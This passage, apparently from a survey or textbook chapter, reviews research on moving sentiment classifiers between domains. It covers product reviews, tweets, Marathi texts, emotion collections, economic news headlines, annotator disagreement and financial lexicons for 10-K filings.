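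Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira reported that their version of the method recovered, on average, 46 per cent of the accuracy that an unadapted classifier lost. When Ziser and Reichart ran it, they found a much smaller gain. Average accuracy rose from 73.1 to 74.3 per cent, which recovered about an eighth of the loss in the table above. For classifiers moved from DVDs to books, accuracy fell slightly.

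The two studies differ in ways that may explain part of the gap. Blitzer and colleagues tested on 400 reviews per category, while Ziser and Reichart tested on all 2,000. Blitzer and colleagues also used equal numbers of positive and negative unlabelled reviews, whereas Ziser and Reichart kept the natural mix, which is mostly positive. The natural mix is closer to practice, since users cannot balance texts without knowing their labels.

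Ziser and Reichart's own version did better, averaging 78.1 per cent, which halves the loss. It replaces the many small classifiers with one neural network that compresses a review's ordinary words into a short list of numbers and predicts all the pivots from that list. They also fixed the network's output weights in advance, using word vectors in which "great" and "excellent" lie close together. This makes the network more likely to give similar numbers to reviews that express the same praise in different words.

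### Which source to choose

The gap between the best and worst source in the table is often larger than the gain from adapting a classifier, so it helps to know in advance which source will lead to the smallest loss in accuracy. Blitzer and colleagues compared this loss with the A-distance between categories, which measures how easily a program can tell two domains apart. The two correlated well, and they suggested using the A-distance to choose a few categories to label whose classifiers would work well on many others.

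Barnes and colleagues used a different measure on the same four categories. It compares how often each of the 10,000 most common shared words occurs in two domains, and equals 1 when the frequencies are identical. Books and DVDs score 0.940, electronics and kitchen appliances 0.908, and the other four pairs between 0.864 and 0.873. The two most similar pairs also have the smallest losses. But the measure ranks books and DVDs as closer than electronics and kitchen appliances, although the loss between books and DVDs is several times larger. It also gives only one number per pair, so it cannot account for the difference between a 13.8-point loss from kitchen appliances to books and a 9.5-point loss in the other direction.

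The study by Sheoran and colleagues allows a similar check across 20 domains. Their neural networks lost an average of 9.9 points over the 380 moves between domains, close to the figure for the four categories. Choosing the best of the 19 possible sources for each target domain would reduce the average loss to 4.7 points.

Sheoran and colleagues rank the sources by how far each model's score drops on other kinds of review, which can mislead because the drop also depends on how well the model scores on its own kind. The model trained on shoe reviews drops most, by 23.2 points on average, and the one trained on tools and home improvement drops least, by 4.0. The shoe model's drop is large partly because shoe reviews are easy to classify, and it scores 95.5 per cent on them. On the 19 kinds each model was not trained on, the shoe model averages 72.3 per cent and the tools model 78.2, a gap of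 about 6 points, compared with 19 between their drops.

Sheoran and colleagues also tested eleven similarity measures by checking how many of each target's three best sources they identified. The best measure, which compares sentence vectors from a general-purpose encoder, found 58 per cent of them, whereas random picks would find about 16 per cent. The researchers conclude that intuition is a poor guide, and cite car products as the best source for clothing reviews. But in their own accuracy table, sports equipment, which many people would have guessed, does better than car products, with 84.0 per cent against 81.5.

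### From reviews to tweets

All these moves are between reviews from a single shop. Barnes and colleagues also moved classifiers from the four Amazon categories to two sets of SemEval tweets, from 2013 and 2016, after removing the neutral tweets. The tweets are less similar to the reviews (0.741 to 0.814) than the reviews are to each other. Tweets also give the classifiers fewer features, an average of 17 compared with 76 for a review in this collection.

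An unadapted classifier reached an average macro-F1 of 59.0 per cent over the eight moves. Ziser and Reichart's method, which had gained 5 points between kinds of review, gained 0.4 points on tweets. A faster variant of the network that Glorot and colleagues had used averaged 49.9, much worse than no adaptation. After training on DVD reviews, it missed 98 per cent of the negative tweets, so it labelled almost everything positive.

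Barnes and colleagues' method reached 65.4. It builds one set of word vectors from reviews and another from tweets, then fits two matrices that map both sets into a common space. Training keeps each word's two mapped vectors close together while fitting the sentiment classifier to the labelled reviews. Unlike structural correspondence learning, the method does not depend on a short text containing one of a limited set of useful words. On the Amazon pairs, however, it was 3.6 points behind Ziser and Reichart's method. Success in moving between two kinds of review is therefore weak evidence that an adaptation method will help with a very different kind of text.

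### One classifier trained on 26 domains

Mansour and colleagues (2013) made the strongest case against elaborate methods of adapting classifiers to new domains. They collected reviews of 25 kinds of Amazon product, hotel reviews from ten cities, and tweets, for a total of 27 domains. For each domain, they trained one ordinary classifier on the pooled labelled texts of the other 26, using single words and word pairs as features, and did not adapt it to the target domain.

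The table shows the accuracy of the pooled classifier and of the target's own model for the 16 domains with at least 1,800 labelled texts. The other 11 had between 28 and 986, too few for a reliable comparison.

| Target | Own model (%) | Pooled classifier (%) | Transfer loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazines | 96.38 | 90.58 | 5.80 |
| Sports and outdoors | 94.62 | 89.23 | 5.39 |
| Tweets | 72.82 | 68.50 | 4.32 |
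| Software | 94.81 | 90.70 | 4.11 |
| Baby products | 91.94 | 89.15 | 2.79 |
| Video | 91.93 | 90.30 | 1.63 |
| DVDs | 91.11 | 89.68 | 1.43 |
| Kitchen and housewares | 93.33 | 92.03 | 1.30 |
| Music | 90.39 | 89.15 | 1.24 |
| Camera and photo | 94.33 | 94.03 | 0.30 |
| Electronics | 92.35 | 92.65 | −0.30 |
| Books | 87.19 | 87.50 | −0.31 |
| Hotels | 95.15 | 96.00 | −0.85 |
| Clothing | 90.87 | 92.81 | −1.94 |
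| Health and personal care | 93.55 | 95.65 | −2.10 |
| Toys and games | 93.80 | 96.27 | −2.47 |

The average loss across the 15 review domains in the table is 1.1 points. The figures for individual domains are less certain, because the pooled classifier's percentages on Amazon reviews are consistent with test sets of only about 130 texts, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points. Across all 27 domains, the difference between the pooled classifier and each domain's own model was not statistically significant.

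Vocabulary may again explain this. On average, two domains in this collection shared only 12.5 per cent of their features, so a classifier trained on one has no weights for most of the useful words in another. The 26 domains together cover many more of these words. Mansour and colleagues also trained 26 separate classifiers and combined their votes in several ways, but these combinations generally did worse than the pooled classifier.

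They repeated the test on the four categories from the 2007 study, which left only three others to pool for each target category. The pooled classifier scored between 79.0 and 82.5 per cent, an average loss of 2.9 points compared with about 10 for a single unadapted source. It was trained on three times as many labelled reviews as each single-source classifier, so some of the gain may come from the amount of data rather than its variety. A user who can add more labelled sources benefits either way.

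The 27-domain test is easier than most real tasks. Mansour and colleagues used only one- and five-star reviews, while the 2007 collection also includes two- and four-star reviews. On the four categories that occur in both collections, their models scored 6 to 10 points higher on the 27-domain reviews than on the 2007 ones. The test also leaves out reviews with mixed feelings and text that expresses no opinion.

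They also balanced the classes. The pooled classifier's average accuracy on the 15 review domains is 91.7 per cent. If it had that accuracy on both classes in the earlier set of 917 positive and 83 negative reviews, half of the reviews it labelled negative would actually be positive.

The tweets are the only target in this test that is not a set of reviews, and both models did badly on them. Unlike the reviews, they had been labelled for mood in an earlier study, and Mansour and colleagues counted "joviality" and "serenity" as positive and "fatigue", "hostility" and "sadness" as negative. A tweet expressing tiredness is therefore a negative example even if it criticises nothing. The loss of 4.3 points may reflect this difference in the task as well as the difference in language. It is also within the margin of error for what appear to be 200 test tweets.

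Mansour and colleagues concluded that adaptation might matter less in practice than researchers had claimed, since star ratings and crowd workers make labels cheap. This is reasonable for someone who wants to classify reviews of a new kind of product. For texts without star ratings, such as internal email, reviews may be the only cheap source of labels, and the study tested transfer to such texts only with tweets.

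### Do many words change polarity?

Words that are positive in one domain and negative in another seem to be uncommon, although textbook explanations of the loss often rely on them. Sheoran and colleagues use the example "unpredictable", which is praise for the plot of a novel and a complaint about the steering of a car. A pooled classifier has a single weight for each word, so if such words were common, evidence from novels and cars would cancel out and the target's own model should be clearly better. The results above suggest that it rarely is.

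Mansour and colleagues also looked for such words directly. They listed the 1,000 features most strongly associated with either class in each domain and examined those that several domains shared. Forty-two features appeared on the lists of 15 domains, and 13 features appeared on the lists of 20. Very few of these changed polarity. "Waste" was negative in all 20 domains where it made the list, "highly" was positive in 22 of 23, and "refund" was negative in nearly all of the 20 where it appeared.

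The exceptions they mention look doubtful. "Highly" changed polarity in tools and hardware, a domain with only 28 labelled reviews, where one or two reviews can decide a word's polarity. "Refund" changed in gourmet food, which had 416 labelled reviews.

However, this search concentrated on features that are strong cues in many domains at once, mostly general words of praise or complaint. It was not designed to find words like "unpredictable", and it would miss a word that changes polarity between two domains and is rare elsewhere.

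Sheoran and colleagues call words that change polarity between domains "chameleon words". "Poignant", for example, is positive for films and negative for clothing or beauty products. One of their eleven similarity measures is based on these words. For every word that leans clearly towards one class in both domains, it compares how often the word appears in positive and negative reviews, and adjusts for how many such words the two domains share. This measure identified 47 per cent of the three best sources for each target. Counting the significant words that two domains share, without considering their polarity, identified 45 per cent, so knowing which words change polarity added almost nothing to the choice of a source.

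For product reviews, missing vocabulary seems to be a much larger problem than words whose sentiment reverses. Both studies used English reviews, so the balance may differ when the kind of text or the language variety also changes.

### Newer models and more distant kinds of text

The classifiers of 2007 and 2013 had no information about words absent from their labelled texts. A pre-trained encoder gets some from its unlabelled training text, but Somani, Babare and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Domain Transfer in Low-Resource Sentiment Analysis*, still found large losses in Marathi, a language of western India. They fine-tuned MahaBERT, an encoder for Marathi, on about 15,000 texts each from film reviews, political tweets, general tweets and subtitles, which people had labelled positive, negative or neutral. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

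| Trained on | Film reviews | Political tweets | General tweets | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78.53 | 73.33 | 66.46 | 61.73 |
| Political tweets | 62.93 | 84.90 | 69.87 | 60.60 |
| General tweets | 67.13 | 70.40 | 78.80 | 67.73 |
| Subtitles | 70.33 | 75.24 | 72.80 | 79.07 |

The film-review model scores 78.5 per cent on its own domain and between 61.7 and 73.3 on the others. It scores only 5 points lower on political tweets than on film reviews, but political tweets are the easiest of the four domains for a model trained on the same kind of text, and such a model beats it there by 11.6 points. Over all twelve moves between domains, the average loss is 12.1 points, slightly more than for the word-based classifiers on Amazon categories. The comparison is rough, because the Marathi texts differ more from each other and have a third label.

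Training on text from the same platform didn't guarantee a small loss. On political tweets, the model trained on general tweets lost 14.5 points, more than the models trained on film reviews or subtitles. Subtitles were the best training source for all three other domains, with an average loss of 8 points, even though they were the shortest texts, at about six words. But models trained on the other domains lost 15.7 points on subtitles. No measure that gives two domains a single similarity score can capture this asymmetry.

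Like Mansour and colleagues, Somani and colleagues pooled domains. Average accuracy on unseen domains rose from 68.2 per cent with one source to 74.2 with two, and did not change with a third. Pooling halved the loss, to about 6 points. Some of the results are hard to explain. A model trained on film reviews and general tweets reached 78.93 per cent on subtitles, level with the model trained on subtitles, but adding political tweets to its training data lowered this to 73.26. Somani and colleagues conclude that choosing complementary domains matters more than adding as many as possible, though nobody has yet shown how to recognise a complementary domain before labelling some of the target text.

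The evidence is much broader for emotion classification, a related but different task. Its labels are usually categories such as anger, fear and joy, not positive and negative, so the losses do not carry over directly to polarity. The *Emotion Hub* by Klinger covers 48 collections of texts, including tweets, news, conversations and literature. XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, had a median transfer ratio of 65 per cent within a kind of text and 53 per cent between kinds. More capable models did only a little better. In moves between different kinds of English text, a simple word-count classifier kept 51 per cent of the score of a model trained on the target collection, XLM-R kept 55 per cent, and DeBERTa, a stronger English encoder, kept 57 per cent.

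Some of the collections have ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how calm or excited the person is) instead of categories. The median ratios for these collections were much higher, at 86 per cent for XLM-R and 90 per cent for DeBERTa. This is encouraging for sentiment analysis because valence is the part of emotion analysis closest to polarity.

But part of the difference may come from the measure. Klinger scored valence and arousal with Pearson's correlation, not macro-F1. If a model rates every text too negative by the same small amount, its correlation doesn't change, but many texts near the borders will get the wrong label when the ratings are converted to positive, neutral and negative. The measure can't be the whole explanation, because Klinger also used correlation to score ratings of how people judge an event, such as how much control they had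 over it, and those reached only 61 to 64 per cent.

Pooling training data also helped with emotion, but less than with product reviews. Klinger trained one general model on all the hand-labelled collections, and it did nearly as well on each collection as a model trained only on that collection. When Klinger left a collection out of the training data, the general model's score on it fell from 89 to 69 per cent of the score of the model trained only on that collection. A typical model trained on a single other collection reached 54 per cent.

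XLM-R kept 48 per cent of the score of the target collection's own model when moved from German to English, and 47 per cent when moved from English to German. Moves between different kinds of English text kept 55 per cent. Besides language, differences in subject, style and labelling rules between the German and English collections can contribute to the gap.

Klinger also tested eight large language models without any labelled examples. They were open models from 2024 and 2025, weaker than the best current ones. On anger, fear, joy and sadness, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters reached an average macro-F1 of 0.65 over 39 test sets, slightly above the 0.63 of an encoder fine-tuned on the target collection, and it beat that encoder on 25 of them. On the full set of labels, the three largest models reached a median of 89 to 92 per cent of the fine-tuned encoder's score, and the smaller ones,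 with 7 to 12 billion parameters, reached 80 to 86 per cent. All of these figures are far above the median for an encoder fine-tuned on a different collection.

The language models were weakest on "no emotion", with F1 scores 0.17 to 0.26 below those of the fine-tuned models. Klinger attributes this to differences in where the collections separate emotion from no emotion, which a short prompt hardly conveys. The fine-tuned models also separated the two differently on new texts. On one set of news headlines, the general model labelled 69 per cent "no emotion", Llama 3.3 labelled 23 per cent, and a model trained only on news collections labelled 1 per cent.

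## Ready-made tools on tweets, reviews and news

Mansour and colleagues could pool 26 domains because they trained their own classifiers. Someone who downloads a finished tool can only choose between tools, and for years there was little evidence to guide that choice. *A Benchmark Comparison of State-of-the-Practice Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Ribeiro, Araújo and colleagues, 2015) reported that researchers at the time accepted any popular tool as valid and ran it exactly as released. The well-known Facebook experiment on emotional contagion relied on LIWC, a word list originally meant for formally written English. Other researchers scored news headlines with SentiStrength, which its makers had designed for informal messages.

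Developers had tested their tools in very different ways. PANAS-t, a mood lexicon, was run on unlabelled tweets about Michael Jackson's death and the release of a Harry Potter film, events for which its developers knew roughly which mood to expect. The Happiness Index was applied to song lyrics from 1967 to 2007. Such tests can show whether a tool follows a large change in mood, but they don't measure its error rate on individual texts.

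### SentiBench

Ribeiro and colleagues first ran 22 tools, four of them paid products, on 18 labelled collections of short texts: social media posts, film and product reviews, and comments on news articles, blogs and TED talks. The version they published in 2016 as SentiBench covers 24 tools.

No tool ranked first on every collection. Agreement between tools varied widely, even on similar collections, so the choice of tool could change the result for the same texts. Most tools were more accurate on positive texts than on negative ones, which tends to make them overestimate the share of positive texts in an evenly divided collection.

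Ribeiro and colleagues had to adapt some of the tools before testing them. Seven of the 22 were bare word lists with no method for scoring a sentence, so the researchers applied VADER's rules to them, which gave drastically better results than averaging the positive and negative words. VADER's rules evidently matter as well as its lexicon, but the scores for those seven lists are for a combination that an ordinary user would not have downloaded. The researchers also had to convert some outputs. The Happiness Index rates texts from 1 to 9, and they counted 1 to 4 as negative, 5 as neutral and 6 to 9 as positive. A narrower or wider neutral band would have changed the tool's score.

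They concluded that users should test candidate tools on the kind of text they want to analyse, and released their data, the code of the free tools and a website for doing so. The ranking is now of historical interest because it predates pre-trained encoders and large language models, but the advice still applies.

In *Investigating the Lack of Consensus among Sentiment Analysis Tools*, Palomino, Varma and colleagues looked for a way to do without labelled test data, which a small company may not have. In 2017 they had run five tools on about 41,000 tweets about diets and found that the tools differed widely in how many they labelled positive, neutral or negative. They then ran seven tools, including VADER, SentiStrength and TextBlob (a Python library with a built-in sentiment scorer), on 1.5 million tweets about the American football championship of February 2020. They concluded that none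 was reliable enough to use alone and that it was better to trust a label only when several tools agreed on it. *Engineers, Aware! Commercial Tools Disagree on Social Media Sentiment* reports the same kind of disagreement among four large commercial products, including those of Microsoft and IBM.

Keeping only the texts on which tools agree is a simple filter, but tools built from similar word lists can make the same mistakes. Tools also agree most easily on plain praise and plain complaint, so a company that keeps only the agreed tweets learns mostly about its most outspoken customers and may lose most of the ironic or mixed tweets.

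### Retuning with 250 labelled texts

A user who can label a few hundred texts has a better option. In *Modular Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Card and Jurafsky (2022) studied a common situation in the social sciences, where one group produces a model and another uses it on a new domain without seeing the training texts. They collected five sets of texts labelled positive or negative: tweets to airlines, general tweets, Amazon book reviews, long film reviews and single sentences from film reviews. They tested on each set in turn after training on the other four. They did the same with five categories of Amazon reviews, using three labels.

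Their main adjustment corrects for the mix of labels. The producer trains the model so that its word weights measure only how far a text departs from the usual mix in its domain, and the user supplies the mix for the new domain. With two labels, the calculation is

odds of positive = (share of positive texts / share of negative texts) × evidence from the words.

The same reasoning made "The room was fine" a probable complaint in the hotel's inbox. The model needs no further training, and the user only has to label 250 texts and count.

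The other adjustment needs no labels and applies to the word-based classifier. It takes each word's value and subtracts the share of the domain's texts that contain the word. If "flight" occurs in 60 per cent of an airline's tweets, its presence in a tweet counts as 0.4 instead of 1, while a word found in 1 per cent of tweets counts as 0.99. This reduces the influence of words that are common only because of the subject.

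The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the sets left out of training.

| | Five sentiment sets (two labels) | Amazon categories (three labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 49.5 | 63.1 |
| Word-based classifier, unadjusted | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| With the label mix from 250 texts | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| With the label mix and the word adjustment | 70.0 | 71.6 |
| The same, with the exact label mix | 70.9 | 71.7 |
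| RoBERTa, unadjusted | 78.9 | 77.2 |

On the Amazon categories, the unadjusted word-based classifier was only about 4 points better than always giving the same answer, and the adjustments doubled that lead. Using the exact label mix added at most a point over estimating it from 250 labels, which makes sense because a 20 per cent share estimated from 250 random texts is uncertain by only about 5 points either way. But an unadjusted encoder was still well ahead of the best adjusted classifier, presumably because correcting the label mix cannot make up for missing vocabulary.

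Chen and colleagues also compared sentiment lexicons, and the newer ones did little better than one from the 1960s. This is likely because most lexicons share a core of general words of praise and blame, so newer ones mainly add words that occur in few texts. It helped to retune the threshold, the score at which a text counts as positive, on 250 target texts. Someone already using a lexicon would therefore probably make better use of their time by adjusting the threshold than by looking for a newer lexicon.

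### Why news is difficult

Reviews give the writer's opinion, but news reports often don't. "Unemployment falls to its lowest level in ten years" expresses no opinion, so the right label depends on what researchers want to measure. Those who study economic news usually want to know whether the news is good or bad for the economy, while a tool built on reviews detects the writer's attitude.

Adding up word scores does not work well even if the question is clear, because the direction of an economic headline depends on both a quantity and what happens to it. Suppose a lexicon gives +1 to "wages" and "rise", and −1 to "unemployment" and "fall". The correct score for a headline is the product of the two word scores, but a lexicon-based tool adds them.

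| Headline | Sum of the scores | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wages rise | +2 | +1 |
| Wages fall | 0 | −1 |
| Unemployment rises | 0 | −1 |
| Unemployment falls | −2 | +1 |

Adding up the word scores gets one headline right, two neutral and the last wrong. No other set of scores would get all four right, because the two good headlines together contain the same four words as the two bad ones. Those words' scores would have to add up to more than zero for the good headlines to come out positive, and to less than zero for the bad ones to come out negative. The same limit applies to any classifier that gives each single word a fixed weight. A classifier that also uses word pairs can learn that "unemployment falls" is good, but only if it has seen that pair in labelled texts. Film reviews cause this trouble less often, because "great" is praise whichever part of the film it describes.

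*What's the Tone? Easy Doesn't Do It* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues, 2020) compared five off-the-shelf tools and two purpose-built word lists with human coders' labels on Dutch economic news. The off-the-shelf tools' results overlapped little, so researchers studying the same newspapers could have reached different conclusions about the tone of the coverage. The tools matched the human coders no better on headlines than on full articles. A small list made for economic news did no worse than large established ones, and performance depended more on the number of relevant keywords in a list than on the number of positive and negative words. The researchers judged the off-the-shelf tools mostly unreliable and unsuitable for research, at least on Dutch economic news.

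This result alone does not show whether the tools were poor or the headlines were hard to judge. *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (van Atteveldt, van der Velden and Boukes, 2021) helped to settle this by testing people and programs on the same Dutch economic headlines. Trained coders and crowd workers did best. Machine learning, especially with neural networks, did much better than the dictionaries but worse than the people, and no dictionary came close to an acceptable level. Since people could judge the headlines well, the difficulty of the headlines does not explain most of the dictionaries' errors. The success of the crowd workers also means that a researcher can get usable labels for headlines without training a team of coders.

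Both studies predate current large language models, whose prompts can include the question ("Is this good or bad for the Dutch economy?"). That should remove much of the mismatch between reviews and news, but someone still has to decide what "good" means. A rise in house prices pleases owners and worries first-time buyers, so two people can label such a headline differently without either being wrong.

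### Where people disagree

Researchers often test tools on texts that people find easy to label. Belfer, Kanagasabai and colleagues point out that builders of sentiment collections commonly discard texts that their labellers strongly disagree on, and that these can make up more than 30 per cent of the labelled tweets. Suppose a tool is right on 85 per cent of the undisputed tweets and 55 per cent of the disputed ones. If the disputed tweets are 30 per cent of the total and the builders discard them, the published score is 85 per cent, but the tool would score 76 per cent on all the tweets. A user would then see accuracy fall by 9 points before any change of domain.

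People disagree more often about how to label texts from some sources than from others. In *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026), three people labelled 1,354 Spanish political posts, and all three agreed on 62.7 per cent. All three agreed on 69 per cent of the Facebook posts and 48 per cent of the YouTube posts. A tool moved from Facebook to YouTube could therefore appear to get worse only because the labels there are less certain.

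Much of the disagreement between annotators is over whether a sentence is neutral. In *NEPSEE* (2026), two annotators labelled Nepali sentences from tweets on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. They chose the same point for only 49.5 per cent of the 4,943 sentences that both placed on the scale, with a kappa of 0.289. But their answers were at most one step apart for 95.6 per cent of the sentences, and in opposite directions for only 2.4 per cent. One annotator used "neutral" for 45 per cent of the sentences and the other for 29.5 per cent. Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between neutral and mildly positive as heavily as one between strongly negative and strongly positive, so it overstates how far apart these two annotators were.

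Tools also have difficulty when people draw the line between sentiment classes differently, and the labelling instructions can make this worse. The labellers for *Analyzing Public Discourse on Urbanism* (2026) judged 300 YouTube comments about cities and transport. They had to label the attitude towards the urban topic, not the video, so "great video!" counted as neutral. VADER would call that comment positive, and a tool that isn't given the instruction has no basis for calling it neutral. VADER's macro-F1 was 0.464, compared with 0.589 for an encoder trained on tweets. The two labellers reached a kappa of 0.53. Of the 75 comments that one of them called positive, the other called 41 positive (55 per cent), 22 neutral and 12 negative.

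Disagreement is much smaller when texts clearly state an opinion and there are only two labels. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), language models matched the human label on 92.25 to 95.25 per cent of statements from film reviews. Most mismatches were on statements that mixed praise and criticism. For example, a human annotator labelled "light, cute and forgettable" positive, while the models GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini both labelled it negative because of the last word, and it is hard to call either label an error.

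Averaging several people's ratings also reduces the effect of individual judgement. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) compares language models' scores with the averaged ratings that Hutto and Gilbert collected when they built VADER. The rank correlation was between 0.87 and 0.95. It was lowest, at 0.87 to 0.90, when the models used a three-point scale, because that scale puts faint and strong praise in the same class.

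### Six raters and one hundred tweets

*Nobody Truly Agrees on Sentiment* (Weigle, 2026) compared six human raters with TextBlob, VADER, Twitter-roBERTa and three open language models on 100 tweets. The raters reached only fair agreement with one another, which on the usual scale means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. *A Battle of Opinions* (Jayanetti, 2025), a post on a research group's blog, gives detailed figures for the six raters and the three specialised tools, apparently on the same tweets. The researchers had collected those tweets, which mentioned Site C in Khayelitsha, a South African township, to study how safe residents felt.

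The table gives Cohen's kappa. The rows for a single rater are averages of the pairwise figures that Jayanetti reports, and the last column is the average agreement between pairs of the six people.

| Compared with | TextBlob | VADER | Twitter-roBERTa | Another rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, three labels | 0.279 | 0.299 | 0.534 | 0.384 |
| One rater, negative or not | 0.314 | 0.357 | 0.626 | 0.427 |
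| Majority of raters, three labels | 0.368 | 0.396 | 0.734 | – |
| Majority of raters, negative or not | 0.405 | 0.496 | 0.876 | – |
| Majority of raters, positive or not | 0.292 | 0.370 | 0.610 | – |

Twitter-roBERTa agreed with the average rater better than two raters agreed with each other. VADER and TextBlob agreed with the raters less, but one of the six raters did worse than either tool, with an average kappa of 0.26 against the other five. Testing Twitter-roBERTa against a single rater could have given a kappa anywhere from 0.37 to 0.72, depending on which of the six did the labelling.

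Agreement between tools did not reliably indicate accuracy here. VADER and TextBlob agreed more with each other (kappa 0.454 on three labels) than either did with the majority of the raters. A user who applied the advice of Palomino and colleagues to these two tools would have kept many tweets that both had labelled wrongly.

The figures also allow a rough answer to the question of how much of a tool's apparent error comes from the people. Suppose again that there are only two labels and that mistakes are independent. The kappa between a tool and a person is then roughly the tool's kappa with the right answer multiplied by the person's. The kappa between two equally good people is roughly the square of one person's kappa with the right answer. Dividing gives

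kappa of the tool with the right answer ≈ (kappa of tool and person) / √(kappa of two people).

For "negative or not", the average kappa between two people is 0.427, whose square root is 0.654. Twitter-roBERTa's kappa with the right answer would then be 0.626/0.654 = 0.96, VADER's 0.55 and TextBlob's 0.48. The tools' kappas with the majority vote are somewhat lower, as expected, because a majority of six can still be wrong.

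Measured against a single rater, Twitter-roBERTa falls 0.37 short of a perfect kappa. Against perfect labels it would fall only about 0.04 short, so nearly all its apparent error on this task comes from disagreement between people. VADER falls 0.64 short against a single rater and would still fall about 0.45 short against perfect labels, so about 70 per cent of its apparent error comes from the tool itself. For TextBlob that share is about three quarters.

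These estimates are rough. With 100 tweets, a single kappa near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.17 either way. The calculation also treats consistent differences in judgment as mistakes. The rater who agreed least with the others may have followed a different but consistent idea of what counts as negative, as the Nepali annotators did with "neutral".

In Weigle's results, the language models did less well than Twitter-roBERTa. Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick agreed substantially with one another (a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80), and moderately to substantially with the raters. Weigle concludes that fine-tuning on texts from the domain remains crucial for social media, which may be true of these three models but does not hold generally. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats several political science studies with newer tools, compares models on 907 tweets about two US Supreme Court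 decisions. The scores of a RoBERTa model trained for Twitter sentiment correlated at 0.659 with the average judgement of three experts. GPT-4 reached 0.789, and the newer GPT-6 Luna, with six labelled examples in its prompt, reached 0.816. The three experts also agreed with one another more than Weigle's raters did (a kappa of 0.72), which left more room for a better model to show its advantage.

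The assumption of independent mistakes is the weakest part of the calculation, especially for tweets about a particular place. Jayanetti does not report where the six raters lived. If none of them knew Khayelitsha, they and the tools could have misread the same tweets. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) shows signs of such an effect. Two coders labelled a sample of the discussions, one working from translations and the other able to read Hindi and Urdu. On sentiment, their kappa with each other was 0.549, while VADER's kappa against the agreed labels was only 0.157. The language model GPT-5.2 did far better, but it agreed more with the coder who relied on translations. Across sentiment and three related questions, its kappa was between 0.654 and 0.739 with that coder, and between 0.541 and 0.595 with the one who could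 read the languages.

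## Professional vocabulary in company reports and software projects

Some of the knowledge a sentiment tool needs is specific to a profession rather than a region. An accountant reads "liability" as money that a company owes, while a general reader may take it as a sign of trouble. Words that switch between positive and negative seem to matter little when a tool moves from one kind of product review to another. Company reports and developers' messages pose a different problem, because they contain many neutral technical terms that sound negative in everyday English.

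### A general word list on annual reports

Companies listed on US stock exchanges file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. Finance researchers have often judged the tone of such documents by counting words from the negative list of the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, which comes from psychology and sociology. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) checked whether this list suits business writing. They expanded its 2,005 entries to 4,187 by adding plurals and other word forms, then ran it on 50,115 filings from 1994 to 2008, about 2.5 billion words.

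Words that are usually not negative in financial documents made up 73.8 per cent of the occurrences that the list classed as negative. Eight terms accounted for about a third of the count.

| Term | Share of the "negative" count (%) | Usual meaning in a filing |
|---|---|---|
| cost, costs | 8.1 | what the company spends |
| tax, taxes | 7.1 | what it pays the state |
| expense, expenses | 6.0 | an entry in the accounts |
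| liability, liabilities | 4.1 | what it owes |
| capital | 3.6 | the money invested in it |
| board | 2.1 | the board of directors |
| foreign | 1.7 | business abroad |
| vice | 1.5 | a vice president |

Six of the 13 words in the invented sentence "The vice president reported to the board on foreign tax costs and capital" are negative in the Harvard list.

Loughran and McDonald then built their own lists. They examined every word that occurred in at least 5 per cent of the filings and considered how a company would most likely use it. This gave 2,337 negative words, including inflected forms. About half of them are also on the Harvard list, and the new ones include "restated", "litigation" and "felony". Loughran and McDonald left out "increase" and "decrease", whose effect depends on what is rising or falling, as in the unemployment headlines.

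They made five more lists: 353 positive words, 285 words of uncertainty ("approximate", "contingency"), 731 words from legal disputes ("claimant", "tort"), 19 strong modal words ("must", "always") and 27 weak ones ("might", "possibly"). The positive list is short because companies often put bad news in positive words, as in "did not benefit". The program therefore checks the three words before a positive word for a negation. It doesn't do this for negative words, since a company is unlikely to write "not terrible earnings".

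On average, 3.79 per cent of the words in a filing are on the Harvard list and 1.39 per cent are on the new negative list. If only 26.2 per cent of the Harvard hits are really negative, those hits make up about 0.99 per cent of the text. Measured against the new list, the Harvard list therefore has a precision of about 26 per cent and a recall of about 71 per cent (0.99/1.39), so it produces many false positives and misses some negative words. These figures rely on Loughran and McDonald's own judgement of the words, and nobody labelled the filings by hand.

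Instead, they tested the lists against the stock market. For each filing, they subtracted the whole market's return from the company's stock return over the four days from the filing date. They then sorted the filings into five equal groups by their proportion of negative words. Returns fell steadily from the least negative group to the most negative with the new list, but followed no consistent pattern with the Harvard list.

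A regression that allowed for company size, industry and other factors gave the same result. The link was statistically significant for the new list (a t-statistic of −2.64) but not for the Harvard list (−1.35). Even for the new list, the link was weak. Filings one standard deviation more negative had returns only about 0.1 percentage points lower, and the whole regression explained about 2.5 per cent of the variation in returns.

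### Weighting the words instead of replacing them

Loughran and McDonald also tried a repair that does not require a new list. They gave each word in a filing the weight

w = (1 + log tf) / (1 + log a) × log(N / df).

Here tf is how often the word occurs in the filing, a is the average word count in that filing (an adjustment for length), N is the number of filings and df is the number that contain the word. The last factor affects the weight most. It multiplies a word found in 90 per cent of filings by log(1/0.9), or 0.11, and a word found in only ten of the 50,115 by 8.5.

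With these weights, the two lists did about equally well, with t-statistics of −3.16 for the Harvard list and −3.11 for the new one. Much of the error therefore came from words that occur in almost every filing, and a formula could remove it without anyone deciding which words were neutral. The formula also reduces the weight of "loss", which is negative but occurs in more than 90 per cent of filings.

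Weighting does not correct for industry-specific words. "Mine" is the most common word from the Harvard negative list in the filings of coal and precious metals companies. In the 1999 filing of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation, it made up over a quarter of the negative count. "Cancer" ranks tenth for drug companies and "crude" seventh for oil companies. Because few companies outside the industry use such a word, the weighting formula gives it more weight. A comparison of tone between companies can then become a comparison of industries, which is why Loughran and McDonald still recommend their own list.

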